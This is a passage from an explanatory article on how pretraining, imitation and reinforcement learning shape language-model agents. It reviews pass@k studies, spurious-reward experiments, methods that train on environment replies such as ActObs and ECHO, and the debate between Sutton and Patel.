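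| Algorithm distillation | Fails | Passes | A context much shorter than an episode prevents improvement | Longer contexts help, up to a few episodes |
| Language models with records of attempts | Partly passes | Passes for new problems of familiar kinds | Most of the benefit disappears | More capable models benefit more often |

In algorithm distillation, improvement began when the context held about one episode, because the network needs information from the previous episode to improve on it. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. The effect of a longer context is less clear for language models. When Song and colleagues expanded a 32-billion-weight model's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, its success rate on competition mathematics rose from 40% to 47%. The version that wrote criticisms of its own work improved more, from 33% to 43%.

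Kwon and colleagues' tests of six models provide the best comparison. Each model received five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems. Seeing attempts with true rewards improved the results of the smallest model, with 4 billion weights, on 10 problems, and those of GPT-5-mini on 39. But for each of these two models, true rewards beat both random and reversed rewards on only 2 problems. Ties counted against true rewards, so these counts may understate their effect, and the models differ in much more than size. Still, GPT-5-mini was much better at using past attempts and showed no sign of relying more on which ones had worked. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, and they cite earlier work suggesting that larger models learn differently from examples in their input.

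## Language-model agents, trained on prediction and then on reward

Rewards that appear in a language model's input seem to affect it only weakly, so reward shapes these models mainly by changing their weights. It usually does so late in training, after prediction has done most of the work. An agent that writes software by typing commands into a terminal typically goes through three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The network predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model.
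2. **Fine-tuning on demonstrations.** The network imitates recorded runs by people or by a stronger model, which is behaviour cloning. Each run alternates between the agent's commands and the terminal's replies, but training normally covers only the agent's tokens. The network reads the replies without learning to predict them.
3. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** The agent attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or software with tests. A method such as GRPO then makes successful attempts more likely. Training again covers only the agent's tokens.

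The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model on people's preferences between answers and uses that model's scores as the reward.

Only pretraining teaches the network to predict how the world responds. The last stage is the only one that uses reward directly, but reward can also affect the demonstrations if developers discard failed runs.

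### Did the base model already have the ability?

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes useful reasoning patterns as arising spontaneously when a model interacts with its reinforcement-learning environment. But a base model might already produce these patterns occasionally, in which case reward only has to make them more common. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

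They measure pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem with p = 0.01 therefore has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

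where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in 16 attempts give a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 77%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on reward. The table follows one model with 7 billion weights as it trained on 2,000 hard maths problems:

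| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, but it solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, one reward-trained model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

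Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on half the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues explain their results by the huge number of possible answers. The model's attempts start out close to the base model's usual answers, and attempts very different from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Reward therefore strengthens answers that the base model already tended to give. They found that the reward-trained model's answers to two sample problems had a high probability under the base model. Imitation didn't have the same limit, since a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning consistently beat its own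 base model, even with many attempts.

### Objections to the pass@k evidence

A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem can reach the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that reward training favours correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. When they repeated the pass@k experiments, they found that reward training could extend what a model can solve in both maths and programming.

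Luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The base model also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Another objection is that the training was too short. NVIDIA reports that ProRL, its method for continuing reinforcement learning much longer, could expand the range of problems a model solves. The gains eventually levelled off, and NVIDIA developed a successor called BroRL. ProRL also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. When Yue and colleagues penalised this drift in their shorter runs, the penalty reduced pass@128, so a penalty alone is unlikely to explain why ProRL did better.

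*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why reward could create abilities. It argues that training improves the small steps a model can already take, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time. It solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts have only a 0.02% chance of success. The model can still learn from reward on three-step problems, because it solves them one time in eight. If this training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, each attempt at the 20-step problem has a 12% chance of success, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

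It is more useful to judge a model by what it can do in a practical number of attempts than by what it could do with no limit. A model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any given text, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so with unlimited attempts, almost anything reward teaches could be described as selection. With a practical limit, reward creates an ability in this example, although prediction had already supplied every step of the solution.

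### Where reward changes an answer

Another approach is to find out which words reward training changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a 4-billion-weight base model alongside its reward-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each token as usual unless the two models' top choices differed, in which case the researchers substituted the reward-trained model's choice. The choices differed at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer.

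| How the model wrote its answers | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two differed | 14.7% |
| The reward-trained model's choice wherever the two differed | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from reward training. The reward-trained model always opened with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered a third of the gain, apparently because it leads the base model towards a more careful kind of answer.

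This fits with the earlier finding that reward can improve a model's performance at maths by adjusting only 13 numbers. However, the reward-trained model had learned to make some choices that the base model ranked lower, so reward had done more than strengthen the base model's preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried a sampling method that makes likely answers even likelier, and it gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

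Borrowing tokens also avoided some of the loss of variety. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model. The combined system isn't a practical way to answer questions because it had to run both models at every token. But the result shows that most of the gain in accuracy doesn't require losing as much variety.

### Rewards given at random

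In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model its developers had already trained heavily on mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement they produced needs another explanation.

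*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and sets out three competing explanations:

- **The training algorithm favours existing habits.** GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability, often to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches its limit at 0.12. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens common behaviours even when rewards carry no information. In this model, one such behaviour was reasoning in the style of computer code.
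- **The model had seen the test.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases. A Llama model could do so in 3.8%.
- **The model was strong to begin with.** Some researchers calculate that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small to matter, and find gains from random rewards in other strong models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could surpass its best-of-16 score from before training. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

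Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on questions made of meaningless tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction could prompt useful behaviour that the model already had, and random updates could then happen to strengthen it.

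These experiments are mostly a warning for the dispute about what reward creates. A higher score on a familiar test after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model learned from the content of the reward. Checking this requires testing the model on new problems and repeating the training with rewards that carry no information.

### Training on the environment's replies

What reward can achieve also depends on the model it starts from. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, changed only the fine-tuning stage. Their method, ActObs, trains an agent to predict the terminal's replies as well as its own actions:

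L = −(Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(reply tokens)) / (N_A + λN_O)

N_A and N_O are the numbers of action and reply tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, while ActObs normally uses a value of 1. The recordings already include the replies and the network processes them anyway, so the method needs no extra data and hardly any extra computation.

The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 50,000 recorded runs, in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks, which rewarded them for passing the tests and did not train them on replies. A control model learned first to predict the replies and then to imitate the actions. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The last two rows use ECHO, a form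 of reinforcement learning that also trains on replies.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| ActObs | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Replies, then actions | 4.4% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| Actions only, then reward | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| ActObs, then reward | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
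| Replies, then actions, then reward | 5.3% | 16.9% | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| Actions only, then ECHO | 5.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| ActObs, then ECHO | 5.9% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

Fine-tuning on replies had no clear benefit by itself, and the larger model did slightly worse. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ActObs model was ahead however many attempts it had. The larger one was less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks with 16, a kind of range that reward training often reduces. Predicting the replies first and then learning the actions didn't have this effect, so the model had to learn both together.

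The differences are small. At 8B, the 3.4-point advantage at pass@16 is three tasks out of 89, or about twice its standard error. The published errors cover only chance variation between attempts, and another training run might have turned out differently. But the smaller model had a similar advantage in a separate test of 225 code-editing tasks, none of which it had trained on. The ActObs version scored 1.0% before reinforcement learning and 13.9% after it, while the version fine-tuned on actions alone went from 1.4% to 9.7%.

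Other controls, tested straight after fine-tuning, show that the content of the replies matters. Pairing actions with replies from other runs cut the 8B model's pass@1 from 7.9% to 3.7%. Unrelated computer logs caused no such drop, presumably because the network could easily distinguish them from replies. A model trained only on replies solved no tasks, since it had never been trained to act.

### Why the replies helped later

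At the start of fine-tuning, weight changes that improved the prediction of actions tended to improve the prediction of replies as well. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83. Within 20 steps it had fallen to about zero, and from then on learning to imitate actions no longer helped the network predict their effects. By the end, the model trained only on actions predicted replies worse than the base model did, so imitation had weakened an ability the model gained in pretraining.

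Reinforcement learning then changed the ActObs model less and left its commands more varied. The extra variety was mostly in the later parts of commands, such as file paths and settings. In one task, the agent tried different settings for a simulated computer until it found one that worked.

Randomness alone doesn't give the same benefit. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues sampled more randomly from the other model to make its choices equally varied, that model's scores changed by at most 0.7 points. Raising λ, the weight given to the replies, from 0 to 1 increased the 8B model's pass@8 after reinforcement learning from 21.0% to 23.6%, but reduced its pass@1 from 12.3% to 11.0%.

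These results connect the two sides of the dispute about reward, because prediction affects how many useful alternatives are available even if reward mainly selects among them. After reinforcement learning, the 8B ActObs model solved three tasks that no model had solved after fine-tuning alone or after ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

### Predicting replies while learning from reward

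Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the prediction of replies to reinforcement learning itself:

L = L_GRPO + 0.05 × L_replies

In the ECHO experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts. A failed attempt gives little information to a model trained only on reward, but it still contains error messages, file listings and test results, which ECHO trains the model to predict.

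Compared with training on reward alone, ECHO raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.7% to 5.2% for the 8B model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14B model. But it raised the score of another 8B model, which had already imitated about 15,000 expert runs, only from 7.6% to 7.9%. In the ActObs experiments, ECHO reduced the pass@1 of the 8B model fine-tuned on actions. ECHO therefore seems most useful for agents that haven't yet learned from demonstrations.

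Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well each 8B model predicted the terminal's replies to a stronger agent's commands. On familiar kinds of task, the average error fell from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token with ECHO, which is like raising the probability given to each correct token from 75% to 93%. Reward alone improved the agent's success but hardly changed this error, although the Sokoban player showed that an agent trained on reward can learn to foresee some consequences of its actions.

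The researchers then removed the reward and trained an ECHO agent only to predict the replies to its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on familiar kinds of task. On two harder sets of tasks, it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points, after the researchers discarded attempts with malformed commands. On a fourth set, where the replies revealed less about what to do next, it fell by 3.9 points.

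The agent had already learned from reward, so prediction was refining an existing policy. With a prediction weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents ended up making useless attempts whose replies were easy to predict. This resembles the dark room problem, although ECHO's prediction loss never directly scores the choice of a command.

### Early experience

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected new examples of actions and their results instead of reusing those in the demonstrations. At each step of an expert's run, the agent tried several other actions and recorded what happened. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, this turned 21,031 expert actions into 189,279 examples. The agent first learned to predict the results, then learned to imitate the expert. It received no reward and trained for no more steps than an agent that only imitated.

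Across eight environments, this method improved on imitation alone for all three models the researchers tested. In a simulated online shop, it raised the success rate of a 3-billion-weight model from 41.8% to 60.2%. A second method, self-reflection, had the model compare the results of its own actions with those of the expert's and explain why the expert's choice was better. The model then learned to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

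The benefits remained after the models went through the same reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, the 3B model reached 92.2% when it started from imitation alone, 97.7% when it had first learned to predict results, and 99.2% when it had first trained with self-reflection. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations reached only 78.9%.

Learning to predict first and imitate afterwards worked here but not in the ActObs experiments, most likely because the training data differed. The model in the ActObs control learned only from the consequences of the recorded actions, while the early-experience agent also learned from the consequences of its own mistakes. Imitation doesn't teach an agent what its mistakes lead to, which is one reason its errors compound.

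Other recent methods vary what the agent predicts. *EnvRL* (2026) also trains the agent to predict states and the actions that connect them during reinforcement learning, and gradually reduces the weight given to these predictions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) chooses which replies to train on by how uncertain the agent was about its action. *Model What Matters* (2026) chooses them by what the agent did next. A long file listing, like a camera image, may contain only one detail that matters, so it makes sense to concentrate on the parts that affect later decisions.

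### Sutton, Silver and Patel on learning from people

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued more broadly that language models learn what a person would say, while an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. He considers a goal essential to intelligence, and doesn't count predicting the next token as one because it doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he said, nothing makes one answer better than another, so a model has no feedback to learn from in ordinary use. He also didn't accept that imitation gives a model useful prior knowledge, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that a system can't have one without some way to find out what is true.

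LeCun mainly objects that text is the wrong thing to predict, whereas Sutton argues that agents should learn from the consequences of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn over long periods of activity from rewards that measure real results. For instance, a health assistant could learn from changes in its user's sleep and heart rate instead of from a person's opinion of its advice. Silver later left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn from experience.

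Patel replied in an essay after the interview that imitation provides a good starting point for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, while AlphaZero started without them. AlphaZero became stronger, but both surpassed the best human players. Human data was therefore unnecessary for Go, but it did little harm. In a messier domain, an agent may never earn its first reward without it.

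The experiments with language agents support Patel on this point. Reward training worked much better on ALFWorld after imitation than without it. Pretraining likewise makes early successes more likely. But the habits it instils also restrict what the agent tries, as Yue and colleagues point out, so pretraining that helps at first could limit later learning.

Sutton's complaint about consequences applies better to standard fine-tuning than to pretraining. Standard fine-tuning trains a model only to imitate actions, and in the ActObs experiments this made models worse at predicting consequences. Training on tokens that were already in the data fixed this, so the problem came from the training method rather than from language models themselves.

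Sutton's complaint about goals applies best to a base model, because reinforcement learning gives an agent a standard of success outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. Silver and Sutton themselves cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Their disagreement with Patel is therefore more about how long human data remains useful than about whether an agent may begin with it.

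### Can such systems go beyond their data?

Language models can do more than reproduce what people have written, because they have proved a theorem that nobody had proved before. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers with formulas that look almost alike. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table, but the theorem shows that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

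Earlier that month, a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

These proofs refute the claim that a system which starts from human text can't go beyond it. They don't show that imitation alone is enough, because leading models also learn from reward, and a system that runs for days can try many approaches and discard those that fail. A proof checker supplies the standard of truth that Sutton said was missing. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of trial and error because a program can check a proof that took great effort to find. The same success is harder to expect in fields such as medicine or politics, where no one can check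 an answer quickly.

The proofs also do not show whether reward creates abilities or selects among existing ones. A new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps, much as AlphaZero's openings consisted of legal moves. Reward training may have made the proofs much easier to find by making each step more reliable, even if the base model could already produce every step. Researchers could measure how much reward contributed by giving a base model the same search time and proof checker, although it might need too many attempts for the test to be practical.
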